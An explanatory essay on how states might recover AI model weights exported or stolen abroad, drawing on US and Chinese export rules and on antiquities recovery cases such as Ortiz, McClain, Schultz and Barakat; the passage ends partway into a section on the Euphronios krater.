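# Recovering dangerous digital assets, such as AI model weights, after they have left the country

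## How a regulated asset leaves a country and what its state may want

Many things are legal to make and own in a country but illegal to take out of it without permission, such as old paintings, missile parts and some kinds of software. In the last two years, governments have begun to restrict the export of AI models too. When a restricted item turns up abroad anyway, the state that restricted it can sue for it, ask foreign police to seize it, negotiate, ban trade in it, put pressure on whoever holds it, or settle for limiting what the holder can do with it. States have tried all of these methods with physical goods for decades, but there are very few precedents for dangerous computer files, and some of the methods may not work on them at all.

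Suppose a developer in California lawfully trains a large AI model in its own data centre. A year later, a complete copy of the model is on a rented server in a country with little reason to help the US government. The developer still has its own copy, and its customers notice no change.

The file on that server contains model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. They take an enormous amount of computing to produce but almost none to copy. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about nine hours. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model for any purpose, and the developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

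The usual legal barrier to such a journey is an export control, a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to give them to foreigners. Courts can punish exporters within the state's reach who did not apply for one. But the state's enforcement jurisdiction, its power to compel, seize or arrest, normally stops at its own border, so it usually cannot reach a file that is already abroad. Congress can pass a law about a server in another country, but US marshals cannot go there and shut it down unless that country's government agrees.

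Even a helpful foreign government cannot return model weights the way it can return a statue. Weights are non-rivalrous, meaning many people can hold and use them at once, so returning one copy takes nothing from anyone who keeps another.

### Four ways out, four aims

The California file could have reached the foreign server in four ways. In a licensed export, the developer asked the government for permission to send the file and received it, usually with conditions. In an unlicensed export, the developer, or someone who held the file with the developer's consent, sent it without asking for permission. In a theft, an intruder or an insider took it against the developer's will. In a publication, the developer made the model open-weight by posting its weights online for anyone to download, and the owner of the foreign server downloaded them.

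Who has a grievance depends on how the asset left. After a theft, the developer and the state want much the same thing, and the developer can bring a claim as the owner. After an unlicensed export, the owner is often the culprit and does not want the asset back, so the complaint falls to the state, which regulated the asset but never owned it. After a licensed export, nobody has done wrong unless the recipient breaks the conditions. Publication may or may not have been lawful, but it leaves thousands of holders, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

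The state may want return, destruction, denial of use or compensation. Return brings the asset home. Destruction eliminates the foreign copies. Denial of use leaves the copies where they are but keeps the holder from getting much out of them, for instance by cutting off access to the chips that run the model. Compensation is money from the exporter, the thief or the holder. Returning a vase also denies its use, since a museum that has sent it home can no longer display it, but returning weights achieves very little by itself because the holder can keep a copy. A state that fears what a model could do in the wrong hands needs destruction or denial, while one that mostly minds the lost commercial lead might accept compensation.

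The table shows how each route would apply to the California file, assuming that the government of the country where the server is located is neither hostile nor especially eager to help.

| How the file left | Return | Destruction | Denial of use | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed export | Only if the licence provides for it | Only if the licence provides for it, and hard to verify | Open: the state can set conditions and revoke the licence | Closed, unless the holder broke the terms |
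| Unlicensed export | Of little value while the holder can keep a copy | Open while few people hold copies | Partly open, through chips, trade and pressure | Open against an exporter within reach, mostly as fines |
| Theft | A strong legal claim, of little practical value | Open while few people hold copies | Partly open, by the same means | Open to the developer, if it can name and reach the thief |
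| Publication | Closed | Closed | Open at the margin, against large hosts and business users | Only from the publisher, and only if it broke a law |

These are judgements, and the two middle rows depend heavily on how soon the state finds out. A file can also change rows, since a thief can steal a licensed copy from a foreign data centre and anyone who holds a copy can publish it. A file cannot move back up from the bottom row, because nobody can recall what strangers have already downloaded.

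### How weights became a regulated export

The United States added model weights to its export controls on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export licensing, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that dealt mostly with AI chips. The rule also added an entry to the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. BIS's notice described the models covered as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", where dual-use means having both civilian and military applications.

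A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and a foreign holder would have needed one to pass them on, even to someone in the same country. BIS planned to deny licences by default for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Taiwan, Britain, Canada and much of western Europe. Companies from the partner countries could have received weights without applying for a licence and kept them in third countries, except Macau and states under a US arms embargo, which include China. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export", so a laboratory might have needed licences for some of its own engineers. To avoid this, BIS exempted the permanent employees of American and partner-country firms.

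Open-weight models were exempt, and their progress raised the threshold for closed ones. BIS did not control a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 5 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 could be exported freely, even though that is three times the nominal threshold. This was sensible, since controlling a model's export does little good when anyone can download its equal. It also meant that a single release, by any developer, could free a whole class of closed models from control. Oddly, an American company could not sell its weights to a bank in Brazil without a licence that BIS expected to refuse, yet it could publish the same weights for anyone, including that bank, to download.

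The BIS rules that bear most on recovery are the storage conditions for weights exported with permission. They were an effort to make up in advance for powers the United States would not have once the weights were abroad. The host had to meet the strictest tier of the US government's cloud-security standard, vet its staff, run a programme against insider threats and keep the weights on machines used by no other organisation. It also had to cap the rate at which data could flow out of every interface that touched the weights. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the host could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed channel. For a four-terabyte file, that threshold is about a quarter of a megabyte per second, less than a high-definition film stream needs. BIS also asked for procedures to prevent the seizure of chips.

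BIS claimed authority over more than the storage rules covered. It asserted control over weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if the data centre contained controlled American chips, and over foreign-made weights that someone had since modified by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or quantization (compression to less precise numbers). A model made from another model's weights in these ways is a derivative model. As sanctions for a data-centre operator that broke its terms, BIS listed loss of approved status, refusal of chips and licences, and other penalties under US law, but it did not list return or deletion of the weights.

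The AI diffusion rule was never put into practice. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply, and 365 days to meet the storage conditions. In May 2025, as the first deadline arrived, the Trump administration withdrew the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, records that BIS had told its officers not to enforce it and had promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export law to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare reported that October.

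China has since drafted its own controls. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with permission. Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. The stated aims include preventing misuse and, in the Ministry of Commerce's words, "ensuring that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

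The draft would ban the export of core technologies of large models trained on the most sensitive national data. It would restrict the core technology of any other large model that meets at least one of three tests, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article on the draft. A model meets a test if its training used at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. The compute threshold is the same as the American figure of 2025. The ranking test shifts as competing models improve, somewhat as the American threshold did, but it also counts closed models.

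Under the Chinese draft, 商务部 exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which 荣 places in the world's top ten, is therefore exempt because its developer has posted the full weights, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters, is not. The exemption may not cover new releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that Beijing, unlike Washington in 2025, regards publishing a restricted model as an export. Both governments left ordinary access to hosted models, which users reach over the internet while the weights stay on servers the developer controls, outside these rules. The Chinese draft would cover installing an unpublished restricted model on machines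 overseas.

The public could comment until 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. But exporters of the listed technologies have already had to register their exports in advance since the day of the announcement, and exports then under way must be registered too. Exporters must give the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) the names of both parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. Registration covers sales of ownership and licences for use abroad. It also covers cases where the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, so an export can take place without any file moving, much as in the sale of the agent company Manus to Meta, which Beijing ordered undone.

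A register of this kind gives the state a first entry in a model's provenance, the documented history of where the model came from and who has held it. The state will need that entry if it later wants to pursue a copy, though the register cannot itself bring one back.

### The public record on theft

Theft is the route that officials and security researchers worry about most, but it is also the least documented. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, identified no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have been reported since.

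The nearest example comes from a US government warning of September 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three agencies accused six AI firms based in China of running large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from the main American model families, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs. It transfers some of the abilities without copying the weights, so it differs from stealing the file and is much harder to fit into any of the four routes. The developers' weights stayed where they were, so there is no stolen copy for anyone to demand, only new models with some abilities derived from the old ones.

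The lack of publicly known thefts is good evidence that no government has yet had to deal in public with a stolen frontier model, but rather weak evidence that nobody has stolen one. A developer whose weights are copied still has the original file, so it must learn of the theft from access logs, an informer, or the model's appearance somewhere else. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Meanwhile, capable weights cross borders every day through publication, the case in which, according to the table, a state can do the least.

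### Why antiquities are the usual comparison

An unlicensed file of AI model weights may be legal to possess in the country where it ends up, so the authorities there may have less reason to seize it than they would most dangerous contraband. They have strong reason to seize stolen plutonium or a shipment of heroin, for example, because possessing either is a crime under their own law.

Antiquities are a closer comparison to model weights. A Roman bronze was made lawfully, and in many countries a private person may own one. The offence is digging it up without permission or taking it out of the country, and often only the country it left treats this as an offence. The bronze may then disappear for years before turning up in a saleroom or museum abroad, in the hands of a good-faith buyer, someone who neither knew nor had reason to know that it was stolen or illegally exported. The buyer has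 paid for it, and the local police have no reason to pursue them. To recover it, the state of origin has to go through foreign judges and officials, often with poor documentation. An AI company that acquires a model from a middleman could end up in much the same position as that buyer, and the state the model left, whether or not it licensed the export, could end up in the position of a state of origin such as Italy or Egypt.

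Antiquities differ from model weights in two obvious ways. A museum that returns a bronze no longer has it, whereas someone who returns model weights can keep a copy. A model can also do its damage in the first week, while a bronze does not become more dangerous during a legal dispute. But countries that lost antiquities have spent decades trying to recover them through lawsuits, seizures, treaties, import bans and bargaining, and the results are on record.

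## Suing for return in a foreign court

The most direct way to recover something from abroad is to sue the holder in the country where it now is. A foreign government can do this much as a private person can. In England, for example, it must show that it owns the object or has an immediate right to possess it. Most governments that lose antiquities can more easily prove that the object left the country without a licence, but courts do not treat that as theft.

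If a collector in Wellington flies to London with a carving she owns, without the export permit that New Zealand requires, she has broken the law and may be fined. But nobody has taken the carving from her, so she still owns it when she lands. If she then sells it to a London gallery, the gallery becomes the owner. New Zealand can tell an English judge that she broke one of its rules, but it cannot identify an owner who has lost anything.

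The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit made the same distinction in *United States v. McClain* (1977), a case about smuggled Mexican antiquities. It reasoned that an export ban is a form of regulation, and that a state can regulate the sale of guns or the price of electricity without owning either. A ban looks a little like ownership because it keeps an object within reach of the state's police and courts, but it doesn't change who owns the object. Importing an illegally exported work of art into the United States was therefore not unlawful in itself, though statutes and treaties make exceptions for some objects.

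A developer that sends its own model weights abroad without a licence is in the same position as the collector. The American rule of January 2025 would have made the export illegal but would not have made the US government the owner of the weights.

### New Zealand and the panels from the swamp

In 1972 a Maori man called Manukonga was cutting a track through a swamp on New Zealand's North Island when he found five carved wooden panels from the front of a raised storehouse. The Te Āti Awa people had hidden them in the swamp during tribal wars early in the nineteenth century, as Fraccaro, Chechi and Renold recount in *Case Maori Panels* (2018). Manukonga took them home without telling the authorities. The next year he sold them for NZ$6,000 to Lance Entwistle, a London dealer, who took them to New York without a permit and telephoned George Ortiz, a wealthy collector in Geneva.

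According to Lord Denning's judgment in the Court of Appeal in *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz* (1982), Entwistle admitted to Ortiz that he had no export permit but assured him that he could pass on a good title, and Ortiz paid US$65,000. Fraccaro and colleagues report that Ortiz also agreed not to show the panels to anyone, including New Zealand archaeologists, for two years. Ortiz knew about the illegal export, so he was not a good-faith buyer in the sense used here.

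The panels might have stayed out of sight in Geneva for decades if kidnappers had not taken Ortiz's five-year-old daughter in October 1977 and demanded $2 million. To cover the ransom, he sent 234 pieces from his collection to Sotheby's in London, which put a colour picture of the panels in its catalogue. The New Zealand government noticed, and on 26 June 1978, three days before the auction, its Attorney-General issued a writ claiming the panels, by then worth about £300,000. Sotheby's left them out of the sale, and the other pieces raised enough money that Ortiz no longer needed to sell them.

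New Zealand relied on its Historic Articles Act 1962. Anyone who knowingly exported a historic article without permission could be fined up to £200, and the article "shall be forfeited to Her Majesty". The outcome depended on when this forfeiture happened. If the panels were forfeited automatically when they left the country, the Crown had owned them since 1973 and Entwistle had no title to sell. If they were forfeited only when officials seized them, the Crown had never owned them.

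The trial judge, Mr Justice Staughton, decided for New Zealand in 1981, but the Court of Appeal reversed him in 1982. Lord Denning relied on a 1786 case about a ship called the *Hope*, whose master had smuggled 60 gallons of brandy into London. Customs officers seized the ship a month later. The judges in that case held that ownership had not changed until the seizure, because until then nobody could be sure that the Crown knew about the smuggling or would act on it. British customs laws had used "forfeited" in this sense ever since, and New Zealand had tied its 1962 Act to its own customs law. The House of Lords upheld the Court of Appeal's decision in *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz* (1983), because New Zealand had never seized the panels and so had no title to them.

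This left a large gap in New Zealand's law. Its officials could seize forfeited goods only inside New Zealand, and only within two years. The state could therefore become the owner of a carving if officials seized it at the docks, but it would need to sue only for carvings that had already left the country, and it could not become the owner of those.

All three Court of Appeal judges also thought that New Zealand should lose even if title had passed automatically. English courts do not enforce another state's criminal penalties or collect its taxes, because a government's power to punish and to tax ends at its border. Lords Justices Ackner and O'Connor thought the forfeiture was a penalty. Lord Denning preferred a broader category of "public laws", which covered anything a state does by virtue of its sovereign authority, including banning the export of art.

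If he was right, better drafting would not have helped New Zealand. But the Lords declined to endorse any of these opinions, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran v The Barakat Gallery Ltd* (2007). Lord Brightman, who gave the only full speech, was even inclined to agree that states would recover more of their historic objects if title vested in the Crown without any seizure.

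Ortiz kept the panels and repeatedly refused to negotiate. After he died in 2013, his heirs said that he had wanted the panels to go home, but they would not give them away. New Zealand bought them in 2014 for NZ$4.5 million, 750 times what Manukonga had received, and they now hang in a museum in Taranaki, near where he found them. Fraccaro and colleagues compare the deal to buying one's own watch back from a thief. The comparison is fair to how the Te Āti Awa must have felt, but it assumes that Ortiz did not legally own the panels, which New Zealand had failed to prove.

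### Laws that make the state the owner

Lord Brightman was describing a vesting law, which makes the state the owner of a class of objects before anyone removes them. If every undiscovered statue belongs to the state, a looter who digs one up is stealing it, and everyone who buys it afterwards is buying stolen property.

Mexico had such a law by the time of McClain, but the law was newer than its officials believed. Four people had tried to sell pre-Columbian figures, pots and beads to an undercover FBI agent in Texas and California. A fifth had offered pieces to the Mexican Cultural Institute in San Antonio, without realising it was part of the Mexican government. Prosecutors charged all five under the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across a state or national border knowing they are stolen. A Mexican deputy attorney general testified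 that Mexico had owned all such objects since 1897. The judge told the jury the same, and the jury convicted.

The Fifth Circuit judges read the Mexican statutes for themselves and found that the date was wrong by 75 years. The 1897 law made ruins and monuments national property but only restricted the export of movable pieces. A 1934 law added objects found in or on the monuments. Mexico did not declare itself the owner of every pre-Columbian object until 1972, and even then it protected existing private owners. So a pot from an ordinary field was probably stolen if it left Mexico illegally in 1973, but not if it left in 1960. The judges reversed the convictions because the prosecution had offered no evidence of when the pieces left and nobody had told the jury that the timing mattered. But they accepted the principle that a declaration of national ownership, together with a ban on export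 without the state's consent, can turn smuggling into theft.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, adopted the same principle in *United States v. Schultz* (2003). Frederick Schultz was a Manhattan dealer whose British partner, Jonathan Tokeley Parry, smuggled antiquities out of Egypt by coating them in plastic to look like cheap souvenirs. Schultz bought one of them, a head of the pharaoh Amenhotep III, for $800,000 and resold it for $1.2 million. He argued that Egypt's Law 117 of 1983, which made antiquities public property, was really an export ban.

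The judges concluded from Egypt's conduct that it owned newly found antiquities. Its officials took possession of every one they learned of, paid the finder nothing, and prosecuted people who had never tried to export anything. The judges upheld Schultz's conviction, for which he had been sentenced to 33 months.

The judges contrasted Law 117 with a New York statute under which the state "owns" all its fish, shellfish and wildlife. In an earlier case, prosecutors had used that statute to argue that undersized clams from Long Island Sound were stolen from the state, and the same court had rejected the argument. A legislature can't turn regulation into ownership just by using the word, and New York claimed ownership only to regulate hunting and fishing. It let licensed people keep what they caught and did not accept an owner's liability when a wild animal attacked someone.

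McClain and Schultz were prosecutions by the American government under an American statute. Iran's suit against the Barakat Gallery is a closer precedent for a government that wants something back, because a foreign state was suing for the objects themselves. The London gallery held eighteen carved stone jars, bowls and cups, 4,000 to 5,000 years old, which Iran said looters had recently dug up in its Jiroft region. State ownership of such objects was not explicit in any Iranian statute, so the trial judge, "with some regret", found against Iran.

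The Court of Appeal reversed him in December 2007. Under a 1979 Iranian law, anyone who found an antiquity by chance had to hand it over for a reward, while digging for one led to prison and the loss of the object. Because nobody except the state could keep, sell or enjoy the object, the judges thought the state owned it, whatever the drafters had called the state's rights.

The judges then dealt with the objection raised in Ortiz, that an English court would be enforcing a foreign state's public law. Their answer depended on how the state had acquired its title. A government that confiscates property from a private owner can recover it in England only if it took possession before the property left the country. The judges borrowed an example from the lawyer F. A. Mann about Princess Olga Paley, whose property Soviet Russia confiscated. Russia's claim to her jewels should have failed if she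 had brought them to England before any official took possession of them, but it should have succeeded, even against her, if officials had held the jewels and someone had then stolen them. Iran had not confiscated anything, because its law covered objects that nobody had yet found. It was therefore suing as an ordinary owner and did not need to have held the objects.

The Art-Law Center notes in *Jiroft Collection* that the ruling for Iran settled only the preliminary issues, on the assumption that Iran's account of the facts was true. Iran would still have had to prove that the jars came from Jiroft.

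### What a claimant must prove against a buyer

The hardest part for the claimant is often proving that the object came from its territory and was found or exported after the vesting law took effect. Looters don't keep records, and similar objects turn up on both sides of modern borders. In McClain, the prosecution's own expert said that some pieces came from Guatemala, Honduras, Panama and Costa Rica, and that others were fakes.

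Dealers also invent provenance. Schultz and Parry made up a 1920s English family collection, called it the "Thomas Alcock Collection", and printed labels that they aged to match. Two of the defendants in *U.S. v. McClain* planned, according to the record of a later appeal, to take the pieces to Europe, "auction" them there and bring them back with bills of sale from European dealers.

Even a claimant with good evidence can lose to a buyer who has acquired a better title. English courts, like most others, decide who owns a movable object by the law of the place where it was when it changed hands. If someone buys the object in a country whose law protects good-faith buyers, they may become its owner, and an English court will normally recognise that ownership. The Barakat Gallery said it had bought the jars in France, Germany and Switzerland under laws that gave it good title. Iran disputed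 this, and the appeal did not decide the point.

A buyer's honesty matters even more in a prosecution. The National Stolen Property Act applies only to people who know the goods are stolen, so an honest buyer commits no crime under it. Schultz had no such defence, because his letters to Parry, some in code, showed he understood the risk.

A developer could show where an exact copy of AI weights came from far more convincingly than an archaeologist can trace a jar, because the copy would match the original bit for bit. A derivative model would be harder to identify. In either case, the claimant would first have to persuade the court that a file is something that can be recovered by lawsuit.

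### The same claim for a file

Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer who worked on high-frequency trading software at Goldman Sachs. On his last day at the bank, in June 2009, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of its source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He then downloaded the code at home in New Jersey and took part of it to Chicago, where he was about to join a start-up that wanted to build a competing system. FBI agents arrested him on his return. A jury convicted him under the National Stolen Property Act and a trade-secrets law, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

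In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit overturned both convictions. The stolen-property law covers "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money", and the court held that code sent over the internet is none of these. It relied on *Dowling v. United States*, a 1985 case about bootleg records, in which the Supreme Court decided that someone who infringes a copyright does not steal goods, because he takes no physical object and does not wholly deprive the owner of its use. Goldman likewise still had its code after Aleynikov copied it. He later carried the code on a laptop and a flash drive, but this made no difference because it had to be goods when he took it.

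Samarth Agrawal worked with similar trading code at another bank, Société Générale, and planned to reproduce its system for a competitor. He printed the code onto thousands of sheets of paper and took them home from New York to New Jersey. In *United States v. Agrawal*, the Second Circuit (2013) upheld his conviction because sheets of paper are goods, which was the difference between the two men's cases under this statute.

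This is a strange place to draw the line for model weights, because it excludes the most likely kind of theft, uploading the file to a foreign server. Someone who walked out with one of the developer's own hard drives might still fall under the Act, though the Second Circuit left that question open in Aleynikov. The judges in that case admitted that code worth stealing is nearly always worth far more than the disk or paper it sits on, but they thought updating the statute was Congress's job.

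Congress did respond to the other half of the ruling, which held that the trade-secrets law did not protect a system Goldman never meant to sell. Within the year, it amended that law to cover products and services used in commerce. An American prosecutor can therefore charge someone who steals weights, if police can catch them. But imprisoning the thief does not bring back the file, and the vesting-law cases are of little help when the statute they relied on does not apply to what was taken.

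English law has reached a similar position through different reasoning. It traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess, such as jars, and rights a person can enforce in court, such as debts. Cryptocurrency fits neither category. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, therefore supported a third category in its 2023 report *Digital assets*, and it treated rivalry as an important sign that something belongs there. A thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it necessarily interferes with another person's making the same use of it at the same time. A bitcoin is rivalrous because whoever spends it no longer has it, but ordinary files, including model weights, are not.

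Parliament then passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which allows a thing to be property even if it fits neither of the two old categories. The Act omits the rivalry test and leaves judges to decide which digital things qualify. A claimant could therefore still argue that model weights are property in England, but the reasoning behind the reform suggests that they are not.

If a file is not property, a state might try to protect the information in it instead. The British government tried this in Australia in the 1980s, when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, wrote a memoir called *Spycatcher*. Britain sued the Australian publisher for breach of Wright's duties of confidence, which came partly from his contract. In form, this was an ordinary private claim, like one a company might bring against a former employee.

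The High Court of Australia rejected Britain's claim in 1988. According to the English Court of Appeal's later summary, the judges considered the interest behind the claim rather than its form. They found that Britain was trying to protect its interests as a government, which an Australian court would not enforce for a foreign state. Britain lost even though the two countries were close allies and many of the secrets concerned intelligence work against common enemies. A government that asks a much less friendly court to suppress a dangerous AI model will probably do no better.

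The English judges in the Barakat case called the Australian test "helpful and practical". They also discussed an earlier English case in which Equatorial Guinea had sued over an alleged coup plot. The court in that case refused to hear claims for what the plot had cost the state, because defending a state and its people is a central function of government. Claims with a public purpose do sometimes succeed. Another Australian court let a receiver, appointed at the request of American consumer regulators, recover the proceeds of a credit-card fraud, because the money was for the victims. But a state that wants weights back because they could help someone build a weapon is pursuing security, and claims with that purpose are the least likely to succeed.

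### Could a state own the weights from the start?

Lord Brightman's remark suggests that a government could fix this problem by passing a law under which every model above some level of capability belongs to the state from the moment it is created. Anyone who then sent the weights abroad without permission, including the company that trained them, would be taking the state's property. This approach worked for Egypt, which raises the question of whether it could work for weights.

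The law giving the state ownership would have to be passed before the model was trained. If the government took over models that companies already owned, an English court would treat this as confiscation, and the state could recover only what it had possessed before the export. Its claim to models trained after the law was passed would be stronger, but could still fail. Iran's law took nothing from anyone, because it applied to objects that had been in the ground for thousands of years without a known owner. A new model has a maker, who paid for the chips and electricity and would own the model if not for the law. A judge who looks at substance could easily decide that this is confiscation too, even though the law was passed before the model existed.

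The ownership would also have to be real. If the government declared that it owned a model but let the developer run it, sell access to it and keep the revenue, its ownership would look a lot like New York's ownership of its clams. To resemble Egypt, the government would have to keep the weights itself, decide who could use them and perhaps lease them back to the company. It would probably also have to pay for them, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. For the most capable models, the cost could be enormous. The Fifth Circuit judges left open whether an American defendant could object to a foreign vesting law that did not provide compensation.

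Copying causes a further problem that did not arise in any antiquities case. The Jiroft jars were in Iran when Iran became their owner, so Iranian law governed their ownership. When someone uploads a model to a foreign server, the original stays where it was, and the server holds a new copy that was never in the country claiming it. In Ortiz, Lord Denning thought that no country could change the ownership of property outside its territory, as a vesting law that covered the new copy would do. The state could reply that the weights are a single body of information wherever the copies are, but it would then be suing over information rather than an object, as Britain did over *Spycatcher*.

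Foreign courts would also have less reason to allow a claim for an AI model than one for antiquities. In the Barakat case, the Court of Appeal held that even if Iran's claim did rest on public law, there were positive reasons to allow it, because countries widely agree that they should help each other protect their heritage. More than 100 had ratified a UNESCO convention on the subject. There is no comparable agreement on AI models, and the country where the server is may want to keep the model.

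So a foreign court would probably not honour a vesting law for weights, at least if the law left companies running their models much as they do now. The state would have its strongest case with a model that it had paid for, trained in its own data centre and never handed to a company, because it would then own the original as a private developer would. But it would still face the problems that the file abroad is a copy and that it is suing for security reasons.

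After a theft, the developer is usually a better claimant than the government because it can sue over its own trade secrets and losses, without asking a foreign judge to protect another state's security. Courts sometimes order companies to stop using copied code. If the developer itself exported the asset without a license, no claimant can sue on these grounds.

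## Seizure and negotiated return: the record for antiquities

A government that would probably lose a lawsuit abroad can still get an antiquity back. A prosecutor in the country where it is held may seize it as stolen property, or the holder may agree to return it in exchange for something. Many of the best-known returns of the past twenty years happened in one of these ways.

Many of the seizures take place in New York, where the Manhattan District Attorney, the local prosecutor, runs an Antiquities Trafficking Unit. Its work avoids some of the difficulties that New Zealand and Iran faced in London, because the foreign state does not sue and no judge has to decide whether to enforce another government's public law. The prosecutors enforce New York's own law on stolen property, though they often need the foreign state's vesting law to show that a newly dug-up object had an owner. In New York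 a thief cannot normally pass on good title, so a museum can lose an object it bought in good faith.

### From a Polaroid to a warrant

In July 2017, prosecutors under Matthew Bogdanos, who leads the unit, obtained a warrant for a Greek vase in the Metropolitan Museum of Art (the Met). Police had held the evidence for it for more than twenty years. In 1995, Italian and Swiss police had raided the Geneva storerooms of Giacomo Medici, an Italian dealer whom a court later convicted of dealing in stolen goods. According to Hyperallergic's *Metropolitan Museum Surrenders Looted Greek Vase*, the police found 3,800 antiquities and close to 4,000 photographs of objects he had trafficked. Many were Polaroids, which looters liked because they did not have to go through a photo lab, where someone might have asked questions.

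Christos Tsirogiannis, a forensic archaeologist, had copies of the photographs. One showed a wine-mixing bowl by Python, a painter who worked in southern Italy in the fourth century BC. The bowl was still crusted with dirt and seemed to be on a pink chair or sofa. Tsirogiannis matched it to a picture on the Met's website and to a lot in a 1989 Sotheby's catalogue. The Met had bought the bowl at that sale for $90,000.

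The type of camera helped to date the picture. The Polaroid SX-70 did not reach Europe until 1972, according to *Three years in the making* (2017) from the Association for Research into Crimes against Art (ARCA), which had published Tsirogiannis's research. Italy had owned antiquities found in its soil since 1939, so a bowl that was still dirty in the 1970s or later had probably been dug up after that and so belonged to the state. This was not quite proof, since dirt can stay on a vase for decades in an attic, and Medici denied any connection with the bowl. But to get a warrant, a prosecutor needed only "reasonable cause" to believe that the bowl was stolen.

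Tsirogiannis emailed the museum in February 2014 to ask for the bowl's full history and received no answer. He published his findings that spring and sent them to Bogdanos three years later. The warrant is dated 24 July 2017, and the museum delivered the bowl by hand the next day, according to Artnet News' *Another Hot Pot?*.

The Met said that it had contacted the Italian culture ministry in 2014, as its agreements with Italy required. *Seizure at Met Interrupts Repatriation*, an article in Cultural Property News, whose publisher is sympathetic to collectors, adds that the museum sent Italy a formal request in December 2016 and was still waiting for guidance when the prosecutors called. The article asks why they seized an object that the museum and the owner were already discussing. But the warrant moved the bowl in a day, after three years of discussion had failed to do so. The case also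 shows that a seizure can go ahead when the state of origin is doing very little.

### A museum that fought back

The low standard of proof matters less when holders give in, as they usually do. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) noted that the unit's seizures seldom meet resistance. It was writing about one that did, the seizure of a headless bronze statue at the Cleveland Museum of Art valued at about $20 million.

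The bronze statue was in a museum in Cleveland, Ohio, but Manhattan prosecutors argued that traffickers had moved it through Manhattan after looters took it from Bubon, an ancient city in south-western Turkey, and before the museum bought it from a New York gallery in 1986. A Manhattan judge signed a warrant on 14 August 2023, and the prosecutors' unit took legal possession of the statue without removing it from the museum. The museum sued, arguing that it had acquired the statue lawfully and that the District Attorney had no authority to seize it (Associated Press, *Cleveland museum sues to stop seizure of statue*, 2023).

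The museum's director, William Griswold, told The Art Newspaper (2025) that the evidence he first saw was "not utterly persuasive". The two sides then worked together for months to gather better evidence. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Cleveland Museum of Art to return prized bronze thought looted from Turkey*, the tests compared soil from inside the statue with other samples, analysed the lead at its foot, and used a 3D model to confirm that it had once stood at Bubon. In February 2025, the museum agreed to surrender the statue and dropped its lawsuit for good, so no court decided whether a Manhattan prosecutor can seize a statue in Ohio.

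### The unit's totals and the Met

The Manhattan District Attorney's Antiquities Trafficking Unit had recovered more than 6,400 antiquities, rare books and works of art by 22 September 2026, according to the office's announcement *D.A. Bragg Announces Return Of 15 Antiquities To The People Of Greece* (2026). The unit valued them at more than $490 million and had returned more than 6,150 of them to 39 countries. It had also convicted 18 people and was awaiting the extradition of seven more.

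All 15 objects that went to Greece that day came from the Met. The next day, the unit handed over 36 antiquities to Syria and took another 13 objects from the museum. That brought its total from the Met since 2017 to 402, according to Apollo's *New York authorities return 36 antiquities to Syria* (2026).

Nayyar (2026) reported in *Value of Looted Objects at Met Museum Tops $95M After New Seizures* that 120 of the objects taken by the end of June were worth between $20,000 and $26 million each. The most expensive one therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the $95 million total, and most of the rest are small pieces. Investigators had subpoenaed the museum's records on objects linked to suspect dealers. More than once, the museum's files helped them because curators had noted that a piece arrived encrusted in dirt.

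The Met disputes the word "seized" for the June objects because its staff sent them to the prosecutors after investigators or museum researchers had flagged them. It also says it has started 18 returns on its own since 2017. Bogdanos replied that the seizures "spoke for themselves". Both accounts can be true, since an institution that expects a warrant has good reason to cooperate.

### Italy's bargain for the Euphronios krater

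Italy pursued the Met's most famous Greek vase without the help of a New York prosecutor. It relied on police work in Europe and on its control over art that the museum wanted to borrow.

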